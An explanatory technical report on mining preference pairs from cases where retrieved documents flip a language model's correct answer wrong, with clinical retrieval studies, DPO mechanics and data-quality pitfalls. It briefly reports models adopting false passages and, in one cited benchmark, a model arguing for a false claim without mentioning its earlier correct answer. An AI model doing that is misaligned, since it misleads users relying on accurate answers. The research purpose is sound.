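# Preference datasets built from a model's own errors with retrieved context

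## When added context turns a right answer wrong

A language model can answer many questions from its parametric knowledge, the information it learned in training and stores as numerical weights. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives the model a second source. A search step finds documents related to the question and adds them to the prompt as retrieved context before the model answers. The term RAG comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which argued for the design because people can inspect a store of documents, and replace it when the facts change, far more easily than they can edit weights.

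Retrieved documents can correct a model's mistakes, but they can also cause it to answer incorrectly when it would have been right without them. Since 2024, several research groups have tried to eliminate this second effect by collecting cases where it happens, pairing each wrong answer with the correct one, and fine-tuning the model on the pairs.

### One question, four outcomes

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for adults with agitation or aggression associated with psychiatric disorders. With no document, the model answered 20 mg. The medical reference page the question was based on gives 30 mg, and with that page in the prompt the model answered 30 mg. When the researchers changed the dose on the page to 45 mg, the model answered 45 mg, but when they changed it to 3 mg or 300 mg, the model went back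 to 20 mg.

A knowledge conflict occurs when the context and the model's parametric knowledge give different answers. Both answers can be wrong, as *KnowPO* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) states explicitly. For example, both are wrong in the olanzapine question with the 45 mg page.

Checking whether an answer is right is a separate matter, and it helps to ask every question twice, once without context and once with it. The table groups the results. The olanzapine figures in the bottom row come from GPT-4o, while those in the top row are a made-up example of a model that had the dose right without context.

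| | Right with context | Wrong with context |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without context** | Stays right (30 mg, then 30 mg) | Harmful flip (30 mg, then 45 mg) |
| **Wrong without context** | Helpful flip (20 mg, then 30 mg) | Stays wrong (20 mg, then 45 mg) |

Retrieval changes a model's accuracy by the number of helpful flips minus the number of harmful ones, divided by the number of questions. An average score therefore doesn't show how many answers flipped each way. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on ten biomedical datasets and found that retrieval usually moved scores by only one or two points. On multiple-choice questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 82.8 percent with no documents and between 77.3 and 80.9 percent with them, depending on the collection searched. The smallest of these losses, 1.9 points, could mean that 1.9 percent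 of answers flipped to wrong and none to right, or that 15 percent flipped to wrong and 13.1 percent to right. A method that repairs harmful flips would have far more answers to fix in the second case.

Retrieved documents can flip a right answer to a wrong one even when none of them is false. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) had GPT-5.4 judge whether research ideas were novel, with and without related papers in the prompt. On one dataset, retrieval turned 22 of the model's correct verdicts wrong. When it wrongly rejected a novel idea, it had typically matched each component to a different retrieved paper and concluded that the whole was a routine combination. Without the papers, it often recognised the same components as known but still judged the combination novel. A flip can also happen by chance, because a model's answers vary between runs. For its closer analysis, the study therefore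 kept only ideas that the model judged correctly in all three runs without retrieval and incorrectly in all three with it.

### From ignoring documents to following them

Early work on knowledge conflicts studied the opposite failure, in which a model ignores the passage it is given and answers from memory. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) replaced the answer in each passage with a different name. One altered passage said that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, but the model still answered Germany when asked whom the US fought in the First World War. One model, trained on news questions, gave the memorised answer instead of the substituted one up to 75 percent of the time. The researchers wanted a system that answers from its documents, so they trained this behaviour away with more altered passages. They scored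 the memorised answer as an error, whereas a harmful-flip study would score it as a success.

In *ClashEval* (2024), GPT-4o gave the document's answer 61 percent of the time when its own answer was right and the document was wrong. GPT-3.5 did so 63 percent of the time and Claude Opus 31 percent. The abstract's figure of "over 60%" holds for only these first two of the six models tested. When the document was right and the model was wrong, each of the six adopted the document's answer in 79 to 90 percent of cases, so a model trained simply to disregard documents would lose those corrections.

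Newer models still abandon their own answers when a document contradicts them. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini, on documents that contradicted their parametric knowledge. On all but one dataset, the models adopted the document's answer in most cases. GPT-5.4 and Claude kept their own answers more often than the other three. When models adopted the document's answer, they most often did so without registering a conflict. When a model did flag the conflict to the user, it was much more likely to keep its original answer.

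*FutureBench* (2026) includes cases in which a model abandoned a certainly correct answer after seeing a false passage. Without a passage, OpenAI's o4-mini named Xavier Becerra as Joe Biden's nominee for health secretary. Under one of the benchmark's prompts, with a passage that falsely named Julian Castro, it answered Castro. The researchers picked 31 later cases of this kind and asked the model to state what it knew and whether the passage agreed. Its replies did not mention the earlier answer, and some of the longer ones argued for the false claim.

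### Two clinical tests

Medicine is where the training method in this report took shape, and two studies from 2026 measured the problem there in some detail.

In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (May 2026), Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues tested eight vision-language models, which take images and text together, on 1,000 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a large hospital collection. Half the X-rays were normal and half showed exactly one of five conditions. The researchers gave each model an X-ray with its clinical text and asked whether the X-ray was abnormal. They then kept the image but replaced the text with a report from another patient who had the opposite diagnosis. They counted the answer that matched the image as correct.

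Accuracy was between 0.66 and 0.83 with the patient's own text and between 0.17 and 0.34 with the other patient's text. Guessing would have scored 0.50, so the models were following the text. GPT-5 dropped from 0.83 to 0.18 and Gemini 3 Pro from 0.83 to 0.17. Swapping only the image lowered these two models' accuracy by one point each.

The study's main measure of harm is the negative flip rate:

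$$\text{negative flip rate} = \frac{\text{cases right before the change and wrong after it}}{\text{cases right before the change}}$$

If "before" means without context and "after" means with context, the paper's formula gives harmful flips as a share of the table's top row. The reported rates under swapped text range from 31 percent for Janus-Pro, a small open model, to 62 percent for GPT-5 and 66 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. At least for the strongest models, these rates look too low under that formula, given the accuracies. If GPT-5 got 83 of 100 cases right before and 18 after, at least 65 of the 83 must have flipped, which is 78 percent rather than 62.

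The "before" score in this experiment comes from the image with its own correct text, so the swap removes good evidence as well as adding bad. The runs with no text at all, in which GPT-5 scored 0.67 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.68, match the two-by-two table more closely. Against that baseline, the misleading report turned at least 49 of GPT-5's 67 correct answers per hundred wrong, or 73 percent. For Gemini 3 Pro, the share is at least 75 percent.

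A report that always contradicts the image is a harsh test, since few retrieval systems would be so consistently wrong. Restrepo and colleagues also ran a milder test, adding up to five earlier reports, mostly on other parts of the body, such as a knee X-ray or a brain scan. They wrote these reports to mislead, with normal findings when the chest X-ray was abnormal and abnormal findings when it was normal. LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, lost up to 18 percent of its correct answers, while GPT-5 lost under 3 percent and Gemini 3 Pro about 1 percent. The strongest models have largely learned to disregard reports on other body parts, but have not learned to doubt a report on the body part in the image. Telling the models to put the image first made no meaningful difference.

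The second study, *When Retrieval Hurts* (September 2026), used an actual search step to choose the documents. Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5 write reports for 100 chest X-rays with the image alone, with the reports of the three most similar X-rays from a pool of 400, and with three deliberately mismatched reports. They counted a retrieval-induced hallucination whenever a finding appeared in the model's report and in the retrieved ones but not in the radiologist's. Their other measure was clinical F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls both when a report misses findings and when it invents them.

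| Reports in the prompt | X-rays with a retrieval-induced hallucination | Clinical F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.201 |
| Three most similar | 76% | 0.402 |
| Three mismatched | 98% | 0.043 |

The zero in the first row is true by definition, because a model with no retrieved reports cannot copy from them. For a better comparison, the researchers checked the image-only reports against the documents the model would have received and found a chance overlap of 18 percent.

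Ordinary retrieval (the middle row) doubled the quality score but, in the same run, put unsupported findings into three out of four reports. The radiologist found no pathology in one X-ray, study 51856263, and the model reported none when given only the image. With similar patients' reports in the prompt, the model added a lung lesion, and with mismatched reports it added six findings. The model copied much of this from the retrieved text. Of the reports written with similar cases in the prompt, 95 percent reproduced at least eight consecutive words that appeared in the retrieved text but not in the radiologist's report, including details of another patient's catheter.

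LLaVA-1.5 is dated and weak at reading X-rays, so its results are limited evidence about current systems. With no documents it missed most of the true findings, and some of its reports counted as right because they contained little. But the cause that Idoko and colleagues identify is in the search step, and a better generator would not remove it. Similarity between X-rays mostly reflects anatomy and how the image was taken, and the search returned at least one abnormal report for 24 of the 28 normal X-rays. Similarity scores also did not separate harmful retrievals from harmless ones. In simulation, a filter that kept only reports with matching diagnoses removed 61 percent of the unsupported material, but it relied on the true diagnosis, which is not available in actual use. Better filters may be developed, but until then some misleading documents will reach the model, and what it does with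 them depends on its training.

### Why correct answers alone looked insufficient

The obvious training remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which shows the model the question, the misleading context and the correct answer, and raises the probability of that answer. For a prompt *x* and a correct answer *y*, SFT minimises the loss −log π(*y* | *x*), where π(*y* | *x*) is the probability the model gives to *y*. This loss has no term for the wrong answer that the context suggests. Zhang and colleagues blame the weak results of earlier fine-tuning on this lack of "explicit negative signals".

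Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) provide some evidence for this argument in *ORPO*. They fine-tuned a small language model on only the preferred replies from a dataset of conversations, and the log-probabilities of the rejected replies rose along with those of the preferred ones. Training had taught the model the dataset's general style, which both kinds of reply shared.

How much this applies to harmful flips depends on the form of the answer. Long replies share most of their wording, so training that makes one more likely can easily make the other more likely too. This is much less of a risk with yes-or-no questions, because probabilities sum to one. If the model puts nearly all of its probability on "yes" and "no", training it towards "no" must make "yes" less likely, with or without a negative example.

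The measured benefit of adding negative examples also varies. In *KnowPO*'s main test, a second stage of training on preferred and dispreferred answers raised the share of responses that followed a conflicting document from 71.1 to 80.6 percent for Baichuan2-7B, but only from 76.0 to 76.1 percent for Llama2-13B. The study rewards models for following relevant documents, so it does not directly test protection against harmful flips, but it shows that SFT alone can bring a model close to the rate reached with both stages.

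### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A preference pair supplies the missing negative example. It consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked preferred and the other dispreferred. A harmful flip, in which added context turns a right answer wrong, provides such a pair with almost no extra work. The preferred answer is the reference answer, which the dataset counts as correct, and the dispreferred answer is the wrong one the model gave with context. *RULE* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) is the first clear example of the method, applied to medical images.

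The usual way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). It replaced a more complicated procedure, in which developers first trained a separate model to score answers and then used reinforcement learning to raise the scores. For one pair the DPO loss is

$$
\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big),
\qquad
\Delta_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)
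$$

- *x* is the prompt, *y<sub>w</sub>* the preferred answer and *y<sub>l</sub>* the dispreferred one (the letters stand for "win" and "lose").
- π<sub>θ</sub> is the model in training, with weights θ.
- π<sub>ref</sub> is the starting model, a frozen copy taken before DPO begins. Papers call it the reference model.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
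- β is a positive constant that the developer chooses. A common value is 0.1.

Δ<sub>w</sub> and Δ<sub>l</sub> are the changes in the two answers' log probabilities since the start of training, measured in nats. A rise of one nat multiplies the probability by e, about 2.72. The loss falls as the preferred answer's log probability rises relative to the dispreferred answer's.

Suppose the question is "Is there any pulmonary nodule?", the X-ray is clear, and a retrieved report mentions a nodule. With that report in the prompt, the starting model gives "No" a probability of 0.30, "Yes" 0.60, and other wordings the remaining 0.10. Before the first update, the model being trained and the reference model are identical, so both changes are 0 and the loss is −ln σ(0) = ln 2 ≈ 0.693. Every pair starts at this loss, however badly the model does on it.

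Now suppose training raises the log-probability of "No" by 1 nat, bringing its probability to about 0.82, and lowers that of "Yes" by 2 nats, bringing its probability to about 0.08. The difference between the changes is 1 − (−2) = 3. Multiplying by a β of 0.1 gives 0.3. Since σ(0.3) is about 0.574, the loss is −ln 0.574, or about 0.554. The model now answers correctly, but the loss has dropped by only a fifth, and training will keep widening the gap between the two answers.

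β sets how soon that pressure fades. With β at 0.5 the same 3-nat difference gives a loss of about 0.201. With β at 0.1 the model would need a difference of 15 nats to get there. A larger β therefore lets the loss level off while the model is still near its starting point, and a smaller one lets it travel further. In the derivation of DPO, β is the weight on a penalty for departing from the starting model.

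DPO's loss depends on how much the model's preference has changed from the starting model's, so it does not show which answer the model would now give. If the starting model had favoured "Yes" by 100 to 1, a gap of 4.6 nats, the same 3-nat improvement would have produced the same loss of 0.554, but the model would still have favoured the wrong answer.

The formula uses only the difference between the two changes. If the log-probability of the preferred answer falls by 1 nat and that of the dispreferred answer by 4, the difference is again 3 and the loss again 0.554, even though the correct answer has become less likely. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) shows this in a toy example where the probabilities of both answers fall towards zero. Several variants of the loss are designed to prevent this.

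According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), when training lowers the probability of an answer, the lost probability tends to concentrate on whatever was already most likely, and this effect is stronger if the lowered answer was unlikely to begin with. The model's own errors are less prone to the stronger effect because they were likely enough for the model to produce them, but this advantage fades as training makes them less likely. On an open-ended question, the probability may also move to a third answer that nobody marked as right or wrong.

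## Mining the errors by answering each question twice

Xia and colleagues built their preference pairs from yes-or-no questions because errors caused by retrieved context are easier to analyse in these than in open questions. With only two possible answers, any probability that one loses goes to the other. The researchers used LLaVA-Med-1.5, an open medical model that takes images and text, and three collections of images with written reports. IU-Xray and MIMIC-CXR contain chest X-rays, and Harvard-FairVLMed (FairVLMed for short) contains photographs of the back of the eye.

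### From an X-ray to a preference pair

The procedure has five steps.

1. Split the training data in two. One part trains the retriever, which learns to match each image to its own report. The other part supplies the questions. A retriever would find unusually good matches for images it had already seen, so errors mined from those images would differ from the errors the model makes on new patients.
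2. Write the questions. GPT-4 reads each report in the second part and writes yes-or-no questions with answers. It then checks them against the report, and the researchers remove by hand any with obvious faults and any that depend on several images or on the patient's history.
3. Ask the model each question with the image alone.
4. Ask it again with the image and the reports that the retriever ranks as most similar to that image.
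5. Keep only the harmful flips, and pair the reference answer with the model's second answer.

This example again uses the clear chest X-ray with a retrieved report that mentions a nodule. Xia and colleagues give the nodule question as an example; the other questions and all the answers are invented.

| Question | Reference | Image alone | With reports | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there any pulmonary nodule? | No | No | Yes | Kept (harmful flip) |
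| Is there a rib fracture? | No | No | No | Dropped (stays right) |
| Is there fluid around the lungs? | No | Yes | No | Dropped (helpful flip) |
| Is the heart a normal size? | Yes | No | No | Dropped (stays wrong) |

The first row gives a pair in which "No" is preferred to "Yes" for this X-ray and question. Because there are only two possible answers, the preferred one is always the answer the model gave from the image alone. Every pair therefore teaches the model to return to its first answer. The dataset leaves out the helpful flip in the third row, which would teach the opposite.

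### How many errors the search found

Xia and colleagues motivated the method by measuring what share of the model's errors with retrieved context were harmful flips, meaning errors on questions it had answered correctly from the image alone. This share, the over-reliance ratio, was 47.42 percent on IU-Xray, 47.44 percent on FairVLMed and 58.69 percent on MIMIC-CXR.

The third row of this table is each ratio multiplied by the model's error rate with retrieval, which gives harmful flips as a share of all questions. This calculation is not from the paper, and it assumes that the ratios and the error rates come from the same test questions.

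| | IU-Xray | FairVLMed | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance ratio | 47.42% | 47.44% | 58.69% |
| Test error rate with retrieval | 22.85% | 33.79% | 32.65% |
| Implied harmful flips on the test set | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Questions searched for pairs | 6,761 | 6,271 | 4,951 |
| Harmful flips found | 1,579 | 2,259 | 1,106 |
| Yield | 23% | 36% | 22% |

On IU-Xray and FairVLMed, the search found harmful flips at more than twice the implied test rate. Both yields are also slightly higher than the test error rates, which count every kind of error, so the model must have been wrong more often on the questions searched than on the test questions.

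The paper does not explain the gap. One possible cause is the number of reports in the prompt, which the paper does not give for the mining step. On FairVLMed, changing that number alone raised test accuracy with retrieval from 66 to 81 percent, so a poor choice during mining could have produced many extra errors.

The yield also depends on how many questions the model can answer without context, because a harmful flip has to start from a correct answer. *Divide-Then-Align* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2025) sorted the test questions of three text datasets by whether a model could answer them without context. Llama-2-7B could answer 244 of 3,610 questions in Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries, and 3,334 of 11,313 in TriviaQA, which consists of trivia questions. Harmful flips could therefore occur on at most 7 percent of the first set and 29 percent of the second. A developer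 with a weak model or an obscure subject may have to search many questions to find enough pairs.

### Choosing how many documents to retrieve

With too few reports in the prompt, the model may lack the information it needs, and with too many it has to cope with irrelevant ones. Xia and colleagues choose the number, *k*, with a procedure from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*. The developer sets a highest acceptable error rate, α, and measures the model's error rate at each candidate *k* on *n* calibration questions with known answers. For each *k*, a statistical test then asks how surprising the measured rate would be if the true rate were above α. The p-value is

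$$
p_k = \min\left(e^{-n\,h(\min(\hat{R}_k,\,\alpha),\,\alpha)},\;\; e \cdot P\left(\text{Bin}(n,\alpha) \le \lceil n\hat{R}_k \rceil\right)\right)
$$

- *R̂<sub>k</sub>* is the measured error rate with *k* reports.
- *h*(*a*, *b*) = *a* ln(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) ln((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)), which grows as the measured rate falls further below the limit.
- Bin(*n*, α) is the number of errors among *n* questions if each goes wrong with probability α.

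In the simplest version, a *k* passes if its p-value is at most δ divided by the number of candidates, where δ is the risk of a false pass that the developer will tolerate. With probability at least 1 − δ, every *k* that passes has a true error rate of α or less. The developer can pick any passing *k*, including the one with the lowest measured error, without weakening the guarantee. If none passes, the procedure returns nothing.

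With ten candidates, a δ of 0.1 and an α of 25 percent, a candidate needs a p-value of 0.01 or lower to pass. A measured error rate of 20 percent gives a p-value of about 0.013 on 500 questions, which is too high, but below 0.001 on 1,000 questions, which is low enough.

The guarantee assumes that the calibration questions are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn separately from the same population. Medical questions written from reports may not be independent. The IU-Xray test set, for instance, has 2,573 questions on only 589 images. Questions about one image share the same retrieved reports, so the model is likely to get several of them wrong together. If the calibration data has the same structure, 1,000 questions carry less information than 1,000 independent ones, and a *k* that passes might have failed a test that accounted for this dependence.

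Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee limits the overall error rate but not the number of harmful flips, which helpful flips can offset in the overall rate. It also applies only to the calibrated model, so fine-tuning requires a new calibration. Xia and colleagues do not report α, δ or the *k* they chose, so the practical strength of their guarantee is unknown.

### Lucky guesses

The most serious weakness of the mining step is that a model can get the first answer right without knowing why it is right. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) gives the example of a physics question that asked whether a violin's resonance frequency goes up or down when the player fits a mute. The model answered "down", but its argument was about the amplitude. The answer was right only because the mute's added mass happens to lower the frequency too. The mining step looks only at the final answer,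 so it cannot find this error.

The problem is large on yes-or-no questions. A model that guesses at random is right without context half the time and wrong with context half the time, so it produces a harmful flip on one question in four. The yields for IU-Xray and MIMIC-CXR are close to that, at 23 and 22 percent.

Guessing can also produce a high over-reliance ratio. Suppose a model knows half of the answers, still gets them right when given context, and guesses independently each time on the other half. All its errors with context are wrong guesses, and it guessed correctly the first time on half of those questions. Its over-reliance ratio is therefore 50 percent, although the context had no influence on it. Two of the three reported ratios are 47 percent, so these two figures alone are weak evidence that the model relied on the reports. Real models tend to repeat their guesses, which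 produces fewer flips, so part of the 47 percent may still be a real effect.

Other results from Xia and colleagues are harder to attribute to guessing. On MIMIC-CXR, retrieval lowered accuracy from 75.79 to 67.35 percent, whereas random guessing would leave it unchanged on average. On FairVLMed, the 36 percent yield is well above the 25 percent that guessing at every question would produce. Retrieval clearly did harm on both datasets, but no one can tell which individual pairs came from questions the model could answer without retrieval and which from questions it had merely guessed correctly.

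Sampling several answers without context removes most lucky guesses. Sun and colleagues count a question as known only if the share of correct samples exceeds a threshold. The table compares three such rules. The middle column gives the chance that a random guesser passes the rule and then answers wrongly with context. The last column gives the chance that a question passes if the model gets it right nine times in ten.

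| Required without context | Random guesses kept as harmful flips | Well-known questions that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | 1 in 4 (25%) | 90% |
| At least four correct out of five | 3 in 32 (9.4%) | 92% |
| Five correct out of five | 1 in 64 (1.6%) | 59% |

The strictest rule cuts the guesses by a factor of 16 but discards four in ten of the questions that the model knows fairly well. That loss is usually acceptable when there are thousands of questions to search. The rule requires up to five answers per question instead of one, since a developer can stop at the first wrong answer.

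Repeated agreement still shows only that an answer is stable. The precision and recall that Xia and colleagues report for IU-Xray imply that the correct answer to about 27 percent of the test questions is "yes". A model that always answered "no" would therefore score about 73 percent, close to the 75.47 percent that LLaVA-Med-1.5 scored without retrieval, and it would pass the five-sample rule on every question it got right. Asking each question without the image would reveal this problem, because an answer that stays the same did not depend on the X-ray.

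Models can also repeat the same wrong answer. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam, running each task five times. Adding an irrelevant passage lowered accuracy from 62 to 49 percent, and some kinds of model then repeated their answers more consistently. Keeping only the wrong answers that a model gives all five times with context would screen out chance variation, but it would not show that the model had understood the passage or had any reason to believe it.

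A pair mined from a lucky guess has the right label, but the model did not know the answer, so training on the pair encourages it to ignore the context and guess.

### Wrong grades and wrong references

Yes-or-no answers can be graded by comparing one word, but open answers are harder to grade. Grading mistakes matter more in mining than in an ordinary test because mining picks out disagreements. Sun and colleagues accept an answer if it contains the reference text, a method they cite as agreeing with human judges about 90 percent of the time. If a model answers 60 percent of questions correctly both times, and the grader rejects one correct answer in twenty because of its wording, nearly 3 percent of all questions would be wrongly recorded as harmful flips, each with a correct answer marked as dispreferred. The grader is more likely to make this mistake on the answer given with context,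 because the model often borrows wording from the documents.

Text matching can also accept answers it should reject. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) reports a case in which "1982" matched part of "1982-83". More capable models make grading harder still because they sometimes give two answers. When the researchers changed a date in the retrieved passages, Qwen2.5-14B gave both the new date and the one it had learned in training, and flagged the source as apparently wrong, in 26 percent of cases. The versions with 3 billion parameters or fewer never did this. A grader that looks only for the reference text would mark such a reply correct, even if its main answer was the false date.

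Xia and colleagues also mined pairs from image descriptions, where one reply makes many claims. They do not say how they decided that a description had gone from right to wrong. The pairs from yes-or-no questions gave better results on all three datasets.

An error in the reference answer does more damage because it can reverse a pair, so that the wrong answer is marked as preferred. Suppose an X-ray shows a nodule but the reference answer is "No". The model first misses the nodule and answers "No", then reads a similar patient's report and correctly changes its answer to "Yes". The dataset records this change as a harmful flip, and training then penalises both the right answer and the useful influence of the context.

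How often this happens depends on how useful the context is. If 5 percent of yes-or-no references are wrong, the share of mined pairs that are upside down is

$$
\frac{0.05 \times \text{helpful flips}}{0.95 \times \text{harmful flips} + 0.05 \times \text{helpful flips}}
$$

If retrieval causes harmful flips on 11 percent of questions and helpful flips on 13 percent, roughly the rates implied for IU-Xray, about 6 percent of the pairs have the preferred and rejected answers swapped. With a better retriever that harms 2 percent of answers and helps 20 percent, 34 percent of the pairs are swapped. Developers therefore have to check the references more carefully as retrieval improves.

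The reference answers in the medical datasets come from GPT-4's reading of a radiologist's report, which may not mention every finding. Xia and colleagues describe the self-check and the manual filter but give no error rate for the answers that passed both. A specialist could estimate that rate by comparing a few hundred mined pairs with the images, which would take far less work than checking every question in the search.

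### Finding the document behind a flip

Xia and colleagues keep a harmful flip without working out which report caused it. Knowing the cause would let a developer discard changes unrelated to the context and see whether the retriever needs repair as well as the model. *Offline-First Quantized AI* (2026), an evaluation of a maternal-health assistant, includes a hand audit of answers with and without retrieval. In seven cases, the answer with retrieval was rated lower, but the auditors could not establish that the retrieved passage was the cause. In one audited case, the search returned a passage on diabetes for a question about convulsions, and none of it appeared in the reply.

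The most direct test is to give the model one document at a time. In *Uplift-RAG*, Qu, Dai and colleagues (2025) score the answer with each document alone and subtract the score without any documents to get that document's uplift. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, a document with an uplift of −1 has caused a harmful flip by itself. They used these scores to train a reranker, a small model that filters and reorders documents before the main model reads them. The reranker has to predict which documents are harmful without knowing the right answer, which is much harder than identifying them when the answer is known. For Llama-3-8B on Natural Questions, it raised the share of exactly correct answers from 35.95 to 37.12 percent. This was a small part of the possible gain, as they put the upper bound for their approach at 51.93 percent.

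Another test, leave-one-out, removes one document from the full set and checks whether the answer recovers. Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compare it with Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages a document's effect over every possible set of the others:

$$
\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\left[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\right]
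$$

Here *D* is the full set of *n* documents, *S* is any subset without document *j*, and *v*(*S*) is the quantity to be explained. Nematov and colleagues set *v* to the log-probability of the model's original answer. For a harmful flip, it is simpler to set *v* to 1 when the answer is wrong and 0 when it is right.

The three tests can give different results even with only two reports. In the first column below, both reports mention a nodule, and either is enough to mislead the model. In the second, only the two reports together mislead it.

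| Test | Either report is enough | Both reports are needed |
|---|---|---|
| One report at a time | Blames both | Blames neither |
| Leave-one-out | Blames neither | Blames both |
| Shapley value | Half the blame each | Half the blame each |

Shapley values always attribute the whole flip to the documents, but they do not distinguish these two situations. They also take a lot of computation, since ten documents form 1,024 subsets. *ContextCite* (2024) reduces the computation by removing random parts of the context and fitting a linear model to the results. One of its examples needed only 32 such trials for a context of 98 sentences. But a linear model adds up separate effects, so it can only approximate cases like those in the table.

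Such cases are common because a search for one question tends to return documents with overlapping content, according to *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026). The method in *Influence Guided Context Selection for Effective Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) therefore removes near-duplicates before testing each document by leaving it out. In *UpliftMem* (2026), which concerns the stored memories of AI agents, scoring retrieved items as a set beat scoring them separately by an average of 5.7 points.

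Abbas and colleagues argue that deleting a passage is the wrong way to test where an answer came from, because the model may produce the same answer from another passage or from memory. Across six models, leave-one-out scored between 0.541 and 0.667 at telling answers drawn from memory apart from those drawn from the passages, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They instead replace a value, usually a date, throughout the retrieved passages and ask again. If the model gives the new value, it used the passages, and if it gives the old one, it used its memory. The titles must be changed too, because in an earlier version they often kept the original date, which roughly doubled the apparent use of memory.

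Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the values without any context. In 191 of those cases, or 87 percent, it still followed the altered passage that contradicted its original answer.

A developer could apply the same edit to a mined pair. In the nodule example, the developer would change the suspect report to say that the lungs are clear, leave the other reports as they are, and ask the question again. If the answer returns to "No", the sentence about the nodule caused the flip. If it stays at "Yes", another report may also mention a nodule, and the developer would have to edit all the reports to learn whether the context caused the flip.

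## Adding the cases in which context helps

Every harmful-flip pair favours the answer the model gave without context, so a model could satisfy all the pairs by ignoring the documents. An invented example shows the harm this could do.

Suppose a model answers 200 questions about chest X-rays, once from the image alone and once with retrieved reports. It is right both times on 110 questions and wrong both times on 40. The reports flip 20 answers from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right, so retrieval raises accuracy from 65 to 70 percent. The table compares three rules the model could learn from these flips.

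| Rule | Harmful-flip pairs satisfied | All pairs satisfied | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the reports | 20 of 20 | 20 of 50 | 65% |
| Follow the reports as before | 0 of 20 | 30 of 50 | 70% |
| Follow the reports only when they help | 20 of 20 | 50 of 50 | 80% |

If the pairs come only from harmful flips, a model that ignores the reports satisfies every pair, and so does one that uses them well. Ignoring the reports is the simpler rule, but it would leave the model five points worse than before training. Once the 30 helpful flips are added, a model that ignores the reports fails on most of the pairs.

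To use the reports selectively, the model also needs some sign of which ones to trust. If the misleading reports look just like the useful ones, no rule can satisfy all 50 pairs, and the model does best by satisfying the pairs from whichever type of flip is more common. The proportion of the two types therefore matters, and Zhang and colleagues varied it in *KnowPO*.

### Three kinds of pair

In *MMed-RAG*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2024) added two kinds of pair to the harmful flips they had used in *RULE*. They kept the model, LLaVA-Med-1.5, and the yes-or-no style of question, and added microscope images of tissue to the X-rays and eye photographs.

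The dataset can also include helpful flips, cases in which the model answered wrongly from the image alone but gave the reference answer with the retrieved reports. The reference answer is the preferred one, and the wrong answer is the dispreferred one.

The other addition tests whether the model is using the image at all. The researchers find the image least similar to the patient's and add noise until almost nothing of it remains. They show the model this noisy image together with the reports retrieved for the real image. If the model still answers correctly, it has probably copied the answer from the reports. On FairVLMed, adding the reports corrected 55 percent of the answers that the untrained model got wrong with the noisy image.

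The nodule question gives an invented example of each kind.

| Pair | Situation | Preferred answer | Dispreferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful flip | The X-ray is clear, but a report mentions a nodule | "No" | "Yes", given with the reports |
| Helpful flip | The X-ray shows a faint nodule, and the reports mention one | "Yes" | "No", given from the image alone |
| Image swap | The X-ray is clear, and the reports mention no nodule | "No", with the real X-ray | "No", with the noisy image |

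The two answers in an image-swap pair can be the same text, with only the image in the prompt differing. If both are "No", training makes "No" more likely with the real X-ray than with the noise, relative to the starting model. If the images were also the same, the two terms in the DPO loss would cancel and the model would learn nothing from the pair.

The sensible answer for a noisy image is "unreadable", but a yes-or-no question doesn't allow it. The pair can therefore make the model more likely to indicate a nodule that appears in neither the image nor the reports. This may do little harm, since real X-rays are rarely pure noise.

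A model can also answer correctly without copying from the reports, since a model that habitually says "no" will often be right even when it cannot see the image. The text of *MMed-RAG* guards against this by requiring that the model answer incorrectly when given the noisy image without reports. The paper's algorithm omits this condition, so it is unclear whether the researchers applied it.

For radiology, Xia and colleagues used 1,989 helpful flips, 1,235 harmful flips and 1,612 image-swap pairs. For eye and tissue images, harmful flips were the most common kind. Image-swap pairs make up a third of the data in all three fields, which suggests that the researchers fixed that share in advance.

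### What each kind of pair contributed

Xia and colleagues trained the model on each of the three kinds alone and on every combination. The scores below are for yes-or-no questions. The paper does not define these scores, but those for IU-Xray match the mean of three measures it reports elsewhere: accuracy, F1 (which combines precision and recall) and AUC (which measures how well the model ranks "yes" cases above "no" cases). For the untrained model, these are 75.47, 64.04 and 67.46, which average 68.99.

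| Training pairs | IU-Xray | FairVLMed |
|---|---|---|
| None, without retrieval | 68.99 | 66.63 |
| Image swaps | 80.19 | 79.42 |
| Helpful flips | 80.27 | 79.35 |
| Harmful flips | 81.30 | 80.07 |
| Image swaps and helpful flips | 82.58 | 82.08 |
| Image swaps and harmful flips | 82.96 | 82.87 |
| Helpful and harmful flips | 83.61 | 83.89 |
| All three | 85.58 | 87.02 |

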